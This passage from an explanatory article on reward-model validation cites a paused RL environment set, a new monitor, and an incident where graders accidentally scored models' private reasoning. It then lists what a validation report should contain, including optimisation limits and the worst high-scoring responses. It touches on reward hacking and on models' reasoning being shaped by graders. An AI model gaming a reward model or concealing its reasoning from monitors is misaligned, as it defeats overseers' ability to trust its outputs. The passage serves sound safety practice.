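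Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it built a new monitor. Some stayed closed until staff could review them by hand. OpenAI disclosed that some of its graders had accidentally scored models' private reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. A test of the graders' accuracy might not have caught this mistake, because the problem was what the graders were reading.

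### What a validation report should state

A useful report lets someone outside the team decide whether a new use falls within the evidence. It should state:

- the exact version of the reward model, and everything it reads when it scores a response
- the permitted uses, the types of prompt they cover, and the limit on optimisation for each
- where the test tasks came from, and how many versions the team had already scored on them
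- accuracy on each band of difficulty, with margins of error and the rate at which experts agree with one another
- how often the gold judge agrees with experts, and how many of its mistakes the reward model shares
- the gold curves, with the policy, optimisation method, number of seeds and highest pressure tested
- the worst responses that experts found among the top scorers, and how many they read
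- the tasks that nobody could label
- the schedule of checks during training, the stopping rule, and the changes that require a new test

In the invented case, the entry for long reinforcement learning would read "not tested", so the next team would know that the 88% score on easy pairs doesn't support using the reward model that way.
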